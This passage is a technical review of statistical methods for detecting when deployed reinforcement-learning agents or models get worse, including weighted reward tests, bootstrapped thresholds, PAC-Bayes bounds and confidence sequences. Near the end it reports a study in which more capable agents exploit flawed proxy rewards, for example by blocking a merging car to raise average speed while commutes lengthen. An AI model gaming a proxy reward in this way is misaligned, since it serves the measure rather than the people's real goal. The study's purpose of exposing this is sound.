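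The paper describes the weights in that sum as always positive, but they can be zero. If two steps each have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.5, Σ₀ has eigenvalues of 1.5 and 0.5, yet the test gives both steps the same weight and G² is exactly 1. The weighted test is equivalent to the plain mean whenever every row of Σ₀ has the same sum. Correlation or uneven eigenvalues therefore don't guarantee that the weighted test will outperform the mean, so an operator should calculate G² from the reference data.

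### When only some steps get worse

Many faults affect only part of an episode, which breaks the assumption of a uniform fall. In HalfCheetah, some changes to the simulated physics lowered rewards mostly in certain parts of the run. The weighted test can then do worse than the plain mean. Suppose that, in the two-step example, the reward falls by 5 points at the second step and stays the same at the first. Over 100 episodes, the plain mean would detect this more than 99.9% of the time. The weighted test would detect it only about 13% of the time, because it gives the second step a weight of 0.01.

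The partial-degradation hypothesis allows for such cases. It assumes that a fraction p of the steps each lose ε, that the others do not change, and that the operator doesn't know which steps are affected. Computing the exact likelihood ratio would require accounting for every possible set of affected steps. An episode of 40 steps with half of them affected has about 138 billion such sets.

Greenberg and Mannor simplify the calculation by assuming that ε is small. For a given set of steps, let a be a column with a 1 for each affected step and a 0 for each of the others, repeated for every episode. The exact method looks for the set that minimises

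aᵀ Σ⁻¹ (X − μ) + ½ε · aᵀ Σ⁻¹ a

The test leaves out the second term, which is small when ε is small. The monitor subtracts the normal means from the rewards, multiplies the result by Σ⁻¹, and adds up the values for each step across the episodes. It then sorts these T totals and sums the lowest pT of them. The power of this test is within order ε of the best possible. Greenberg and Mannor set p to 0.9 in their experiments, so the test discards the highest tenth of the totals and keeps most of the information.

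They argue that the omitted term matters little in practice, because any method should detect a large fall easily. The two-step example is an exception. With p = 0.5, the test uses the lower of the two steps' totals. Over 100 normal episodes, the standard deviation is 10 for the first step's total and 1 for the second's. The noise in the first total puts the alarm threshold at about −16.4. A fall of 5 points at the second step moves its total only to about −5, so the test has a power of 5%, no better than chance. The omitted term would be 250 for the first step and 2.5 for the second. Including it would rule out a 5-point fall at the first step, and the exact likelihood ratio would detect the fall almost every time.

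The partial test therefore helps when the affected steps have weights similar to the rest, but not when the damage is confined to steps with very low weights. To cover the second case, Greenberg and Mannor also run a test on the plain mean, which requires a method for setting thresholds when several tests run at once.

### Setting the threshold by simulation

Greenberg and Mannor's method for this is Bootstrap for False Alarm Rate control (BFAR). A bootstrap estimates how much a quantity varies by drawing many new samples from recorded data. The usual version draws single observations, which would destroy the correlations between rewards, so BFAR draws whole episodes instead.

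The procedure uses p-values. A p-value is the probability, under normal conditions, of a statistic at least as low as the one observed. To calculate it, the program joins reference episodes into many artificial records of the same length as the real one, cutting the last episode short if necessary, and counts how many have a statistic at least as low as the real record's.

The operator chooses a false alarm rate, such as 5% per monitoring run of 30 episodes, and one or more lookbacks, meaning the number of recent episodes that each test covers. BFAR then goes through these steps:

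1. Create B simulated runs and store a p-value of 1 for each.
2. For each run, draw whole episodes at random from the reference data, with replacement, and join them end to end. Draw enough for the monitoring run itself and for the longest lookback before it.
3. Move through the run as the monitor would in deployment, and stop at every point where it would carry out a test.
4. At each stop, calculate a p-value for every lookback and every test statistic in use.
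5. If a new p-value is lower than the stored one, store it instead. By the end, the stored value is the smallest p-value in the whole run.
6. Sort the smallest p-values from all B runs and return the one that cuts off the permitted share, here the lowest 5%. The monitor will raise an alarm in deployment whenever a p-value falls below this number.

Suppose B is 1,000 and the 50th-lowest stored value is 0.002. With 0.002 as the threshold, about 50 of the 1,000 simulated runs would have set off an alarm. Every run used normal data, so all of those alarms would have been false, and the false alarm probability is about 5%.

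The simulation also accounts for the overlap between tests. In Pendulum, a task where the agent must keep a pole upright, Greenberg and Mannor tested 20 times per episode with lookbacks of 3 and 30 episodes, so a run of 30 episodes contains 1,200 tests. A Bonferroni correction would require a p-value below about 0.00004 for each test. BFAR repeats the same overlapping tests in every simulated run, so its threshold is only as strict as necessary. The short lookback helps detect large, sudden falls, and the long one helps detect small falls that become visible only over many episodes.

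Estimating p-values by simulation limits how small they can be. With 999 artificial records, the lowest possible p-value is 1/1,000. If more than 5% of healthy runs reach that minimum, the threshold equals the minimum, and the monitor can never raise an alarm, however badly the agent performs, because no p-value in deployment can fall below the threshold. Greenberg and Mannor's program checks for this and outputs a message advising the operator to use more artificial records or accept more false alarms.

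BFAR runs once, before deployment, and took about 30 minutes per task and test statistic on a single processor core. It kept false alarms close to the intended 5% in simulations, but the bootstrap is an approximation. Researchers later developed monitors that have guaranteed error rates and don't use a bootstrap.

### What the method assumes

The same frozen policy must produce both the reference data and the deployment rewards. It does not have to be a good policy, because the test compares its current performance only with its past performance.

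Normal episodes must also be independent and come from the same distribution, which Greenberg lists as one of the method's two main assumptions. Outdoor robots may violate it. Suppose the weather moves all of the delivery robot's returns on a given day up or down together, with a standard deviation of 3 points, while the overall standard deviation remains 10. The average of 25 trips from one day then varies much more than the average of 25 trips drawn from different days. A test designed to raise a false alarm 5% of the time would raise one about 18% of the time. BFAR would not correct this, because it draws trips at random and so mixes trips from different days.

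The other main assumption is that representative reference data exist and include any harmless variation the operator wants the monitor to ignore. For a machine that runs continuously rather than in separate episodes, these data can be recordings from other machines of the same kind, provided that the machines perform alike.

Estimating the covariance matrix requires enough reference data. An episode of 1,000 steps has 500,500 separate variances and covariances. Greenberg and Mannor reduced this number to 820 in HalfCheetah by averaging rewards over blocks of 25 steps. Even with only 100 reference episodes, the largest weights went to the right part of the episode, though some other weights were still noisy.

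The test also requires episodes of equal length and an invertible covariance matrix. The delivery robot meets neither condition if the operator uses its rewards second by second. Its trips vary in length, and at many time steps it loses exactly 0.1 points on every trip, so the variance at those steps is zero. The operator could instead divide each route into ten stretches and add up the rewards within each. The proof of optimality also assumes that a fault lowers the mean rewards without changing their covariances, but a loose wheel might make the robot more erratic as well as slower.

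Finally, the monitor must receive the deployment rewards step by step. A customer's rating of the whole trip would be enough to compare mean returns, but not to show how rewards varied during the trip. The same calculations work for any quantity recorded over repeated episodes, such as the robot's battery charge, but an alarm would then mean only that this quantity had fallen.

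## 2021: what the first simulations found, and where the test failed

Greenberg and Mannor tried their weighted test on three simulated tasks, where they could alter the physics or the scoring and know exactly when the change began. In most cases it was more powerful than the standard tests, often by a wide margin. But in a pendulum task it could miss a real drop in reward or raise an alarm when the average reward had gone up.

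### Three tasks with deliberate faults

Greenberg and Mannor trained an agent on each task with A2C (advantage actor-critic), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, and then froze its policy. Pendulum and HalfCheetah are the pole-balancing and running tasks described earlier, and in Humanoid a simulated person has to walk without falling. The monitor first received reference episodes, then 100 separate blocks of test episodes for each kind of change.

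| | Pendulum | HalfCheetah | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps per episode | 200 | 1,000 | 200 |
| Reference episodes | 3,000 | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| Episodes per test block | 30 | 50 | 30 |
| Lookbacks, in episodes | 3 and 30 | 5 and 50 | 3 and 30 |
| Tests per episode | 20 | 40 | 10 |
| What changed | control cost, noise in the actions, pole length, pole mass | control cost, mass, gravity | control cost, leg size |

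The control cost is a penalty that grows with the square of the force the agent uses. It is usually a small part of the reward, which depends mainly on the pole's angle and speed in Pendulum and on running speed in HalfCheetah. Some of the other changes did not make the task itself harder. A shorter pole, for example, is not necessarily harder to balance, but the agent had learned with the original pole and could not adapt.

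In one scenario nothing changed, so any alarm was false. In the others, the fault was present from the start of the block. Normal episodes came before each block, because a real monitor would already be running when a fault appeared. The long lookback therefore contained mostly normal episodes at first. The bootstrap procedure, BFAR, set the thresholds to give a 5% chance of a false alarm per block.

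The experiments compared six tests: the plain mean, CUSUM, Hotelling's test, the weighted test for a uniform fall, the partial test that drops the highest tenth of the totals, and a combined test. CUSUM also used the reference data, since the program divided each reward by the usual standard deviation at that step. Two other ways of scaling the rewards did not improve CUSUM's results.

### What the tests detected

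False alarm rates were close to 5%, although the rewards were neither independent nor normally distributed. This was a fair trial of the procedure because BFAR had set its thresholds from the reference episodes alone. However, a monitor with a true rate of 5% will produce one to nine false alarms in 100 blocks about 97% of the time, so the experiment could not reliably distinguish a rate of 5% from one of 7%.

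The new tests detected increases in control cost in every block of all three tasks, usually within a few episodes. They did equally well when noise disturbed the agent's actions in Pendulum. The plain mean and CUSUM had very low detection rates in these scenarios. In Pendulum, the plain mean detected no deterioration even when the control cost tripled.

The scale of the Pendulum reward explains that last result. In the standard task, the control cost is 0.001 times the square of the torque, and the torque cannot exceed 2. Tripling the cost therefore lowers the reward by at most 0.008 points per step, or 1.6 points over an episode. But an episode that starts with the pole hanging down can lose well over 100 points before the agent gets it upright, while one that starts upright loses almost nothing. If returns have a standard deviation of 80 points, the average of 30 episodes has a standard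 deviation of 14.6, and a single test at the 5% level would detect a fall of 1.6 points only about 6% of the time.

The weighted test can detect this loss because it gives the most weight to the part of the episode where rewards hardly vary. In Pendulum, the variance at some steps was up to 100,000 times the variance at others. If an episode had just two uncorrelated rewards whose variances differed by that factor, the plain mean would need about 25,000 times as many episodes as the weighted test to detect a uniform fall with the same power, according to the formula for G².

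Greenberg and Mannor count any fall as a deterioration, and argue that detecting slight changes early gives operators time to act before those changes grow and cause damage. But an operator who tolerates losses of up to five points would find an alarm for a loss of 1.6 points a nuisance. They leave tests that permit a small fall to future research.

A higher control cost changes only the score. The frozen policy doesn't respond to it, so the pole moves exactly as before. This scenario models more expensive electricity well, but a worn motor would usually change the movement too.

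The two lookbacks suited changes of different sizes. When the control cost in HalfCheetah rose by 30%, the five-episode lookback detected the loss quickly. A rise of 10% was too small to show up in five episodes, and only the 50-episode lookback detected it. Detection could therefore take time even with the new tests. In an example on Greenberg and Mannor's conference slides, the combined test has a 40% chance of detecting a deterioration after 10,000 time steps, or ten episodes of HalfCheetah.

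### When 100 steps were better than ten episodes

Greenberg and Mannor also ran single tests on HalfCheetah, each on a fixed amount of data. In some scenarios, the plain mean and CUSUM detected the fault more often from the first 100 steps of an episode than from all 1,000. Sometimes even ten whole episodes gave a lower detection rate than those 100 steps. Hotelling's test also did better near the start of the first episode.

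This happened because the later parts of a HalfCheetah episode are much noisier than the beginning. Suppose an episode has ten parts with uncorrelated, normally distributed rewards. The standard deviation is 1 in the first part and 15 in each of the others, and a fault lowers the reward in every part by 1 point. At the 5% level, the tests would have the following power:

| Data | Plain mean | Weighted test |
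|---|---|---|
| First part of one episode | 26% | 26% |
| One whole episode | 8% | 27% |
| Ten whole episodes | 17% | 94% |

The other nine parts add 9 points to the loss that the plain mean is used to detect, but they raise the standard deviation of the return from 1 to 45. The plain mean would need about 20 whole episodes to regain the power it had after one tenth of an episode. The weighted test gives the noisy parts little weight, so extra data do not reduce its power.

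CUSUM only partly corrects for the noise. It divides each reward by its standard deviation, but the best weight for uncorrelated rewards is one divided by the variance. In the example, CUSUM would give a noisy part 1/15 of the first part's weight instead of 1/225.

### The longer and shorter pendulum poles

The same weights caused the worst failures. The weighted test assumes that rewards fall by the same amount at every step. When Greenberg and Mannor lengthened the pole in Pendulum, rewards fell at the noisy steps but rose slightly at the steady ones, which the test weights most heavily. The small rise could therefore hide the larger loss.

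With a shorter pole, the test could raise an alarm even when the mean reward over the whole episode had increased, because rewards fell at the heavily weighted steps.

Both errors occur in the two-step episode from the previous section, where the reward variances are 1 and 100. If the reward at the steady step falls by 0.5 and the reward at the noisy step rises by 3, the expected return rises by 2.5, yet over 100 episodes the weighted test raises an alarm more than 99% of the time. If both changes are reversed, the expected return falls by 2.5. The plain mean detects this loss about 80% of the time, but the weighted test almost never does. Because its score has gone up, the weighted test is less likely to raise an alarm than if the rewards had not changed.

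Greenberg and Mannor present the alarm for the shorter pole as an advantage, since the environment had changed and might get worse. That is reasonable for a monitor meant to catch early signs of trouble. But for an operator who wants to know whether the agent's expected reward has fallen, the alarm is false. BFAR does not guard against it, because its 5% limit applies only when the environment is exactly the same as in the reference data. A mixture of gains and losses fits neither of the two hypotheses that the test compares.

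The partial test was less sensitive to the problem because it can drop some of the steps that have improved. It worked well under increased gravity in HalfCheetah, where the weighted test did poorly. In Pendulum, the weights differed too much for dropping steps to help.

### Running two tests at once

The combined test calculates one p-value with the plain mean and another with the partial test, then takes the lower one. BFAR sets a threshold for that lower value, so running a second test does not raise the false alarm rate.

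Only the combined test gave reasonable or better results in every scenario, including the changes to the pendulum's length and mass. With the longer pole, the plain mean could detect the loss that the heavily weighted steps hid. In the other scenarios, the combined test was never far behind the better of the plain mean and the partial test.

Each component needs a stricter threshold, which lowers its power. If a single test has 80% power at the 5% level, sharing that 5% equally between two tests reduces its power to about 70%. The overall loss is usually smaller, because the components tend to raise false alarms on the same data and BFAR allows for the overlap. The other component may also detect a fault that the first one misses. Greenberg and Mannor describe the loss of power as small.

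Combining the tests does not prevent the alarm for the shorter pole, however. The monitor raises an alarm when either component has a low enough p-value, so an improvement in the plain mean cannot cancel an alarm from the partial test. An operator could prevent such alarms by also requiring the mean return to have fallen, but would then lose most of the early warnings that make the weighted test attractive.

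### How many reference episodes are enough

Ten thousand reference episodes are easy to collect in a simulator, but the delivery robot would need 250 days at 40 trips a day. Greenberg and Mannor therefore repeated some of the single HalfCheetah tests with smaller reference sets. The results with 3,000 episodes were nearly the same as those with 10,000. With 300 episodes, about a week of trips for the robot, the distribution of the test statistic under normal conditions was still stable enough to set the false alarm rate reliably.

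Even 100 reference episodes gave similar power in the two scenarios tested, a 30% rise in control cost and a 10% cut in gravity. If data are scarce, an operator can also simplify the covariance matrix by assuming that steps far apart in the episode are uncorrelated.

These were single tests, and a monitor with a long lookback needs more reference data. The average of 300 reference episodes is uncertain, which raises the false alarm probability of a test on the plain mean of 50 new episodes from a nominal 5% to about 6.4%, averaged over possible reference sets. With 100 reference episodes it would be about 9%. A monitor also uses the same reference set for as long as it runs. If those episodes went unusually well, every later test would raise false alarms too often, and BFAR could not correct the error because it draws its simulated runs from the same episodes.

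### Sudden faults in a simulator

In each of these experiments, the fault began at full strength. Brakes and joints usually wear gradually, which makes a loss harder to detect. Suppose the delivery robot's returns have a standard deviation of 10, and its expected return falls by 0.05 points with every trip. After 50 trips the expected return is down by 2.5 points, but the average over those trips is down by only about 1.3. A single test on all 50 trips would detect the decline about 23% of the time. If the whole 2.5 points had been lost at once, the same test would detect it about 55% of the time. The simulations therefore probably understate how long it takes to detect slow wear.

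The simulator also generated each episode independently, as the method requires. The false alarm results therefore do not cover conditions that lower the returns of many trips together, such as a week of rain. The simulator supplied an exact reward at every step, but on a real street rewards can be wrong or missing, for example when a bump sensor is faulty or a customer forgets to confirm a parcel.

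Greenberg and Mannor chose which faults to simulate. A higher control cost was the only fault they simulated in all three tasks, and its effect is close to the uniform fall that they designed the weighted test to detect. The number of scenarios in which that test outperformed the others therefore doesn't estimate how often it would do so on real machines. That would depend on how often real faults resemble a higher control cost and how often they resemble a longer pole, which an operator could learn only from records of real breakdowns.

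## 2021 to 2022: alarms with guaranteed error rates

Two methods from 2021 and 2022 have proven limits on their false alarm rates, whereas Greenberg and Mannor did not prove that their bootstrap would always keep false alarms near 5%. Both methods replace the reward with a cost or loss between 0 and 1, where higher is worse, and assume almost nothing about how the costs are distributed. As a result, they often need more data to detect the same decline.

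### A bound on the expected cost

Farid, Veer and colleagues (2021), in *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning*, train a policy with a method that also gives an upper bound on its expected cost. If costs in deployment exceed the bound by more than chance can explain, conditions have become harder for the robot. They use "out-of-distribution" only for changes that raise the expected cost.

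A policy's average cost on its own training data is too flattering, because training favoured policies that did well on exactly those data. PAC-Bayes theory (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") adds a penalty to correct for this. The procedure has four steps:

1. Before looking at the training data, choose a probability distribution P₀ over possible policies, called the prior.
2. Collect m training environments at random, such as m different mugs for a robot arm to grasp.
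3. Train by shifting the distribution towards policies with low costs. The result is the posterior, P.
4. Draw one policy π from P and freeze it.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the policy's expected cost under training conditions is then no higher than

C̄ = C_S + √( [D₂(P‖P₀) + ln(2√m / (δ/2)³)] / 2m )

where C_S is its average cost on the m training environments. D₂ is the Rényi divergence, which measures how far training moved the distribution away from the prior. A policy that training fitted closely to the data gets a larger penalty, since more of its good score may be luck. The penalty shrinks as m grows. With δ = 0.01 it is at least 0.14 for 500 environments and at least 0.033 for 10,000.

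An operator who can record fresh episodes from the frozen policy can get a smaller margin from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent numbers between 0 and 1 is likely to be from its expected value. For the same δ, the margin is about 0.07 with 500 fresh episodes and 0.015 with 10,000. The advantage of PAC-Bayes is that the training environments also serve as the reference data.

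### Testing deployment costs against the bound

The robot then runs n trials in deployment. Let τ be the amount by which its average cost exceeds C̄, or zero if it does not. By Hoeffding's inequality, the p-value is at most

exp(−2nτ²)

provided that the training bound holds. Suppose a robot arm has a bound of 0.25, and each trial costs 1 if the grasp fails and 0 if it succeeds. Eight failures in ten trials give τ = 0.55 and a p-value of at most exp(−2 × 10 × 0.55²) ≈ 0.002. Four failures in ten give τ = 0.15 and a limit of about 0.64, which is no evidence of anything. If the arm kept failing 40% of the time, the limit would take about 67 trials to fall to 0.05.

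That wait is long partly because the inequality has to hold for every possible distribution of costs between 0 and 1. If costs can only be 0 or 1, an exact binomial test gives a p-value of 0.22 for the four failures and needs only about 30 trials.

Farid and colleagues also give a version based on confidence intervals. It subtracts a margin γ = √(ln(1/δ′)/2n) from the average deployment cost and raises an alarm if the result is still above C̄. The probability of a false alarm is at most δ + δ′. With δ = 0.01, δ′ = 0.04 and ten trials, γ is 0.40, so the arm with eight failures triggers an alarm (0.8 − 0.40 = 0.40, above 0.25).

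The two versions apply the same rule, since the p-value limit reaches a level α exactly when τ equals √(ln(1/α)/2n). The p-value version did marginally better in the experiments, which is to be expected because it used a level of 0.05, while the interval version had only 0.04 left after allowing 0.01 for the training bound.

A reversed version of the test can report that conditions are normal. It does so when the average deployment cost plus γ is no higher than a lower bound on the training cost, C_S minus the same penalty. If neither test succeeds, the result is "unknown". "Normal" here means that the expected cost is no higher than in training, and the test can establish this only when deployment costs are clearly lower. A robot working in exactly its training conditions will therefore almost always get "unknown", however many trials it runs. To confirm that such a robot is working normally,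 an operator would have to add a tolerance to the test.

The guarantee limits how often the detector gives a wrong answer. Farid and colleagues at one point describe this error rate as the probability that conditions are normal once the alarm has gone off, but that is a different quantity because it depends on how common faults are.

### Mugs, bowls and a drone

In the grasping experiments, a robot arm trained on 500 simulated mugs. A grasp succeeded if the arm lifted the mug by 10 cm without the gripper's palm touching it. Farid and colleagues report a cost bound of 0.1 with δ = 0.01. The formula above cannot give less than 0.14 for 500 mugs, so their bound presumably comes from a tighter inequality from a step in their proof.

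They then made the task harder in two ways. During training, each mug stood somewhere in a square 10 cm across. The detectors raised an alarm once the square was 40 cm across in simulation and 50 cm across on a real arm. When bowls replaced the mugs, the alarm came after four bowls in simulation and three on the real arm. New mugs in the usual positions did not set it off.

Farid and colleagues needed only three bowls, but they recalculated the result after each attempt, and the guarantee covers only a single test on a number of trials fixed in advance. If an operator tests after each of ten trials, the proof guarantees only that the probability of a false alarm is at most 41% (0.01 + 10 × 0.04). Farid and colleagues leave continuous testing to future work.

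The other task was to fly a small drone past cylindrical obstacles. In simulation, the cost was 0 if the drone stayed at least 500 mm from every obstacle, and it rose to 1 at contact. Farid and colleagues compared their detectors with two standard ones, maximum softmax probability and MaxLogit, which measure how far the policy's network scores one manoeuvre above the others. In one test they replaced the usual nine obstacles with four in random positions, which left the expected cost almost unchanged. Maximum softmax probability raised an alarm in 100% of the test sets and MaxLogit in 98.6%, compared with 0.1% for the cost-based detectors. The standard detectors also detected small harmful changes sooner, but an operator could not have told those alarms from the ones raised by harmless changes.

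On the real drone, each test used ten flights. A fan at full strength, producing wind of up to about 5 metres per second, set off the alarm. The drone's depth images do not show wind, so a detector that relied on the policy's outputs could not have found this fault. Narrowing the gaps between obstacles did not set off the alarm. The p-value was at most 0.19 in that test, and the average cost was about 0.29 above the bound, which is more than a quarter of the whole cost scale. With only ten flights, the average cost would have had to be about 0.39 above the bound to set off the alarm.

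### Whether a robot can measure its own cost

All of this requires knowing the cost of every deployment trial. Farid and colleagues call that a relatively benign assumption in robotics, because costs often have a physical meaning and the robot's sensors can measure them. For example, a depth sensor can record how close a drone came to an obstacle, and a camera or force sensor can check whether a gripper is holding something.

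That is a fair answer to Müller and colleagues for tasks of this kind. It covers the delivery robot's bumps but not the condition of the parcel's contents or the customer's opinion. The hardware test also shows that the assumption can easily depend on laboratory conditions. Software simulated the drone's depth sensor, generating images from obstacle positions supplied by a motion-capture system. A drone outdoors would need a real sensor, and a fault in that sensor could corrupt the policy's input and the measured cost at the same time.

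The test can also count failures only after they happen. That is acceptable when a robot drops three bowls, but not when it hits three pedestrians. Farid and colleagues suggest predicting the robot's performance in advance as a direction for future research.

### Bounds that hold at every check

Podkopaev and Ramdas designed their method for continuous monitoring of prediction models. A model's loss might be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and its expected loss is called the risk.

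An ordinary 95% lower confidence bound has a 5% chance of being wrong each time an operator computes it. A confidence sequence is a series of bounds L₁, L₂, … that share a single error probability:

P(L_t ≤ R for every t ≥ 1) ≥ 1 − δ

where R is the true risk. The operator can look after every observation, and stop whenever the evidence is strong enough, without any further correction.

One way to construct such a sequence, which Ian Waudby-Smith and Ramdas developed, uses imaginary bets. To test whether the robot arm's failure rate could be as low as 0.25, a gambler starts with a capital of 1 and bets on failures. Each trial multiplies the capital by

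1 + λ(Z − 0.25)

where Z is the loss and λ is the size of the bet, chosen from past trials only. With λ = 1, a failure multiplies the capital by 1.75 and a success by 0.75. If the failure rate really is 0.25, the average factor is 0.25 × 1.75 + 0.75 × 0.75 = 1, so the game is fair. Ville's inequality states that the capital in a fair game has a probability of at most δ of ever reaching 1/δ. For δ = 0.05, the target is 20. Six failures in a row would take the capital to 28.7 and rule out a failure rate of 0.25 or less. The lower bound L_t is the smallest rate that the bets have not yet ruled out.

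The alternative is to divide the permitted error, δ, among an endless series of ordinary tests. Podkopaev and Ramdas tried giving the i-th test a share of δ/2ⁱ or 6δ/(π²i²), both of which sum to δ. With the first scheme and δ = 0.05, the 20th test would have a significance level of about 0.00000005. Betting gave tighter bounds than either scheme at every sample size they considered.

### The alarm rule

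The risk may change during deployment, so Podkopaev and Ramdas monitor the running risk, which is the average expected loss over all the cases so far:

R̄_t = (1/t) × (E[loss₁] + … + E[loss_t])

The betting method assumes a constant mean. For drifting data, the paper uses another confidence sequence, the conjugate-mixture empirical-Bernstein bound, which allows the mean to change from one case to the next.

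The operator also computes an upper bound U on the risk under normal conditions, from a separate sample that the model did not train on, and chooses the tolerance ε. The monitor raises an alarm when

L_t > U + ε

If both bounds are correct and the running risk is within the tolerance, then

L_t ≤ R̄_t ≤ R_normal + ε ≤ U + ε

at every t, and there is no alarm. A false alarm therefore requires either U to be too low, which has probability at most δ_S, or some L_t to be too high, which has probability at most δ_T. The probability that at least one of two events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, even if they are related. The false alarm probability is thus at most δ_S + δ_T, and Podkopaev and Ramdas usually give each half of the total.

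This limit applies to the whole deployment, however long it lasts, while Greenberg and Mannor's 5% applies to 30 or 50 episodes. It also accounts for errors in the reference data, which the bootstrap could not correct. But the uncertainty in U never shrinks during deployment. In the main simulation, 1,000 reference cases put U about 2.5 percentage points above the estimated error rate, and the tolerance was 5 points, so the monitor could miss a 6-point rise indefinitely.

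### Drifting classes, shifted digits and fog

In that simulation, a model had to separate two overlapping classes, and one class made up 25% of the normal cases. Podkopaev and Ramdas changed that share to values between 10% and 90%. At 75%, the model's error rate rose from about 13% to about 26%. They ran each setting 250 times with up to 2,000 cases. Larger harmful changes set off the alarm more often and sooner, and bounds that adapt to the variance of the losses had more power to detect harmful changes than Hoeffding's.

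In another simulation, the share rose from 25% to 85%, by 10 points after every 200 cases. The monitor consistently detected the harm, but the running risk is slow to reflect a recent decline. With a tolerance of 5 points, the current error rate becomes too high at the 401st case, but the running risk doesn't become too high until about the 945th.

Other tests used image classifiers. A small network trained on clean handwritten digits was tested on digits that were blurred, shifted in a random direction or crossed by a zigzag line. With a tolerance of 10 points, only the shifted digits consistently set off the alarm, although they look the least damaged to a person. The result was the same for five separately trained networks. For a model that outputs a set of possible labels for each photograph, only the densest of three levels of artificial fog was consistently harmful.

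Conformal test martingales, an established way to detect any departure from a stable stream of data, did not distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones. They behaved in much the same way when Podkopaev and Ramdas tested them on two slow drifts, one harmless and one harmful. They also missed a harmful change that was already present when monitoring began, because the data were stable from then on.

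### Old successes and late results

After a long good record, the running risk can be slow to reflect a new fault. If the delivery robot works normally for 1,000 trips and then earns 10 points less than normal on every trip, its average return over the whole deployment takes another 250 trips to fall by 2 points.

Podkopaev and Ramdas mention the remedy of starting a fresh test at every observation and raising an alarm when any test does. This weakens the guarantee to an average of at least 1/δ observations before a false alarm, which for δ = 0.05 is only 20 trips. To guarantee an average of 2,000 trips, or 50 days of work for the robot, the operator would have to set δ to 0.0005 and accept slower detection.

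*On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (Timans, Verma and colleagues, 2025) instead tests whether the expected loss has exceeded a fixed limit at any moment. The method also uses bets and does not require independent observations. A fault that begins late still takes longer to detect, because new evidence has to outweigh the earlier evidence that all was well. Using only recent observations shortens the delay, but can cause more false alarms if those observations are misleading.

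Individual results can also arrive late. Podkopaev and Ramdas designed their method to accept results after a delay or in batches. Their experiments process data in batches of 50 but don't test the effect of a delay. If every case is eventually scored in its original order, the proof still applies, but detection takes longer. If customers confirm parcels three days after delivery, the robot will make 120 more trips before the operator sees the first result affected by a fault. But if failures are reported at once and successes days later, the first results to arrive will look worse than the robot's real performance. Results that never arrive are a harder problem, which *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) and *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* address by estimating some or all of them.

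### Applying the guarantees to returns

To use either method on a reinforcement learning agent, the operator can treat each episode as one case and convert its return G into a loss. Suppose the delivery company counts any return below −100 as −100, so that all returns lie between −100 and 100. The loss is then

(100 − G)/200

A normal return of 80 becomes a loss of 0.1, and a fall of 5 points raises the loss by 0.025.

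The wide range makes Hoeffding's inequality very slow to detect a drop. Suppose the operator knows the normal average exactly, and the average return in deployment is 5 points lower. A single test at the 5% level would raise an alarm after 11 trips with the usual bell-curve approximation, but only after about 2,400 with Hoeffding's inequality. Bernstein's inequality, which uses the standard deviation of 10 points as well as the range, needs about 104 trips. A confidence sequence that adapts to the variance has a similar advantage over Hoeffding's inequality, but it needs somewhat more data than a single test because it stays valid at every check.

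The operator could speed up detection by choosing a narrower range, such as 0 to 100. The test would then treat a trip that ended at −60 like one that ended at 0, so it could miss a fault that made bad trips much worse.

| | Weighted test on rewards | Cost bound from training | Confidence sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference data | Episodes from the frozen policy | The training environments | A separate scored sample |
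| Main assumptions | Independent episodes with the same distribution | Independent trials, costs from 0 to 1 | Independent cases, losses from 0 to 1; the mean may drift |
| False alarms | About 5% per 30 or 50 episodes, set by simulation | At most 5% for one test, proved | At most 5% over the whole deployment, proved |
| Tolerance | None | None, but the gap between the bound and the true cost has a similar effect | Chosen by the operator |
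| Earliest alarm | During an episode | After a fixed number of episodes | After any episode |

The weighted test got most of its power from the pattern of rewards within each episode, which is lost when whole episodes are converted into losses. If the control cost tripled in Pendulum, the very noisy loss that the two guaranteed methods monitor would rise only a tiny amount, and with any reasonable tolerance the confidence sequence would correctly raise no alarm.

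The assumption that trips are independent remains a weak point. A rainy week can lower the returns of many trips together, and the meaning of an alarm would then depend on the method. The running risk averages over the conditions the robot met, so by that measure performance has fallen and the alarm is correct. The operator would still have to find out whether the robot or the weather caused the decline.

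An operator could also combine the approaches by calculating each episode's weighted score, rescaling it to between 0 and 1, and monitoring it with a confidence sequence. The proof would still hold, and the monitor would recover much of the lost power. But the guarantee would apply to the weighted score, which can fall while the return rises, as it did with the shorter pendulum pole.

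## Settings in which comparing rewards gives the wrong answer

The weighted test's errors with the pendulum came from its weights, but an operator who compares plain averages and applies every statistical correction can still draw the wrong conclusion. This can happen because the reward does not measure what the operator wants, or because the two sets of rewards come from work that is not comparable.

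### Higher rewards, worse results

Engineers often train an agent on a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what they care about. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, built nine flawed proxies for four simulated tasks: traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and an Atari game. They trained agents of different sizes on each proxy and also scored them on the true reward, which expresses the real goal. More capable agents earned a lower true reward in five of the nine cases, and the fall was abrupt in four of those five.

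One task was to control a car joining a busy highway. The true reward depended mainly on average commute time, but the proxy used the cars' average speed. Small networks let their car merge, which slowed the traffic slightly, while larger ones stopped it on the ramp. The many cars on the highway then drove faster, so the average speed rose, but the average commute became much longer because the stopped car's passengers were stuck.

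An operator who replaced the small network with the large one and compared proxy rewards would have seen an improvement. Checking beforehand that the proxy and the true reward usually rise and fall together would not have helped, because a correlation across runs of one policy does not show what a different policy will do. Pan and colleagues measured this correlation over 30 runs per policy and found it was positive in most cases, including some in which the true reward later fell.

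Pan and colleagues also proposed a detection task, Polynomaly, for use when the true reward is unavailable. The detector is given a trusted policy, which people have checked and found acceptable, and must classify another policy as acceptable or problematic. The baseline detectors run the unknown policy and compare its action probabilities with the trusted policy's in the same states. Each detector's score is the probability that it rates a random problematic policy as more anomalous than a random acceptable one, so guessing would score 50%. Scores ranged from 45% to 89%, and each of the three detectors scored below 60% on at least one of the five tasks. On the pandemic task, one detector scored 45% and another 88%, and an operator could not have known in advance which to use. The scores are also rough because each task had only 10 to 23 policies. A score of 81% on the smallest task means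 17 correct comparisons out of 21.

### When the reward signal is corrupt

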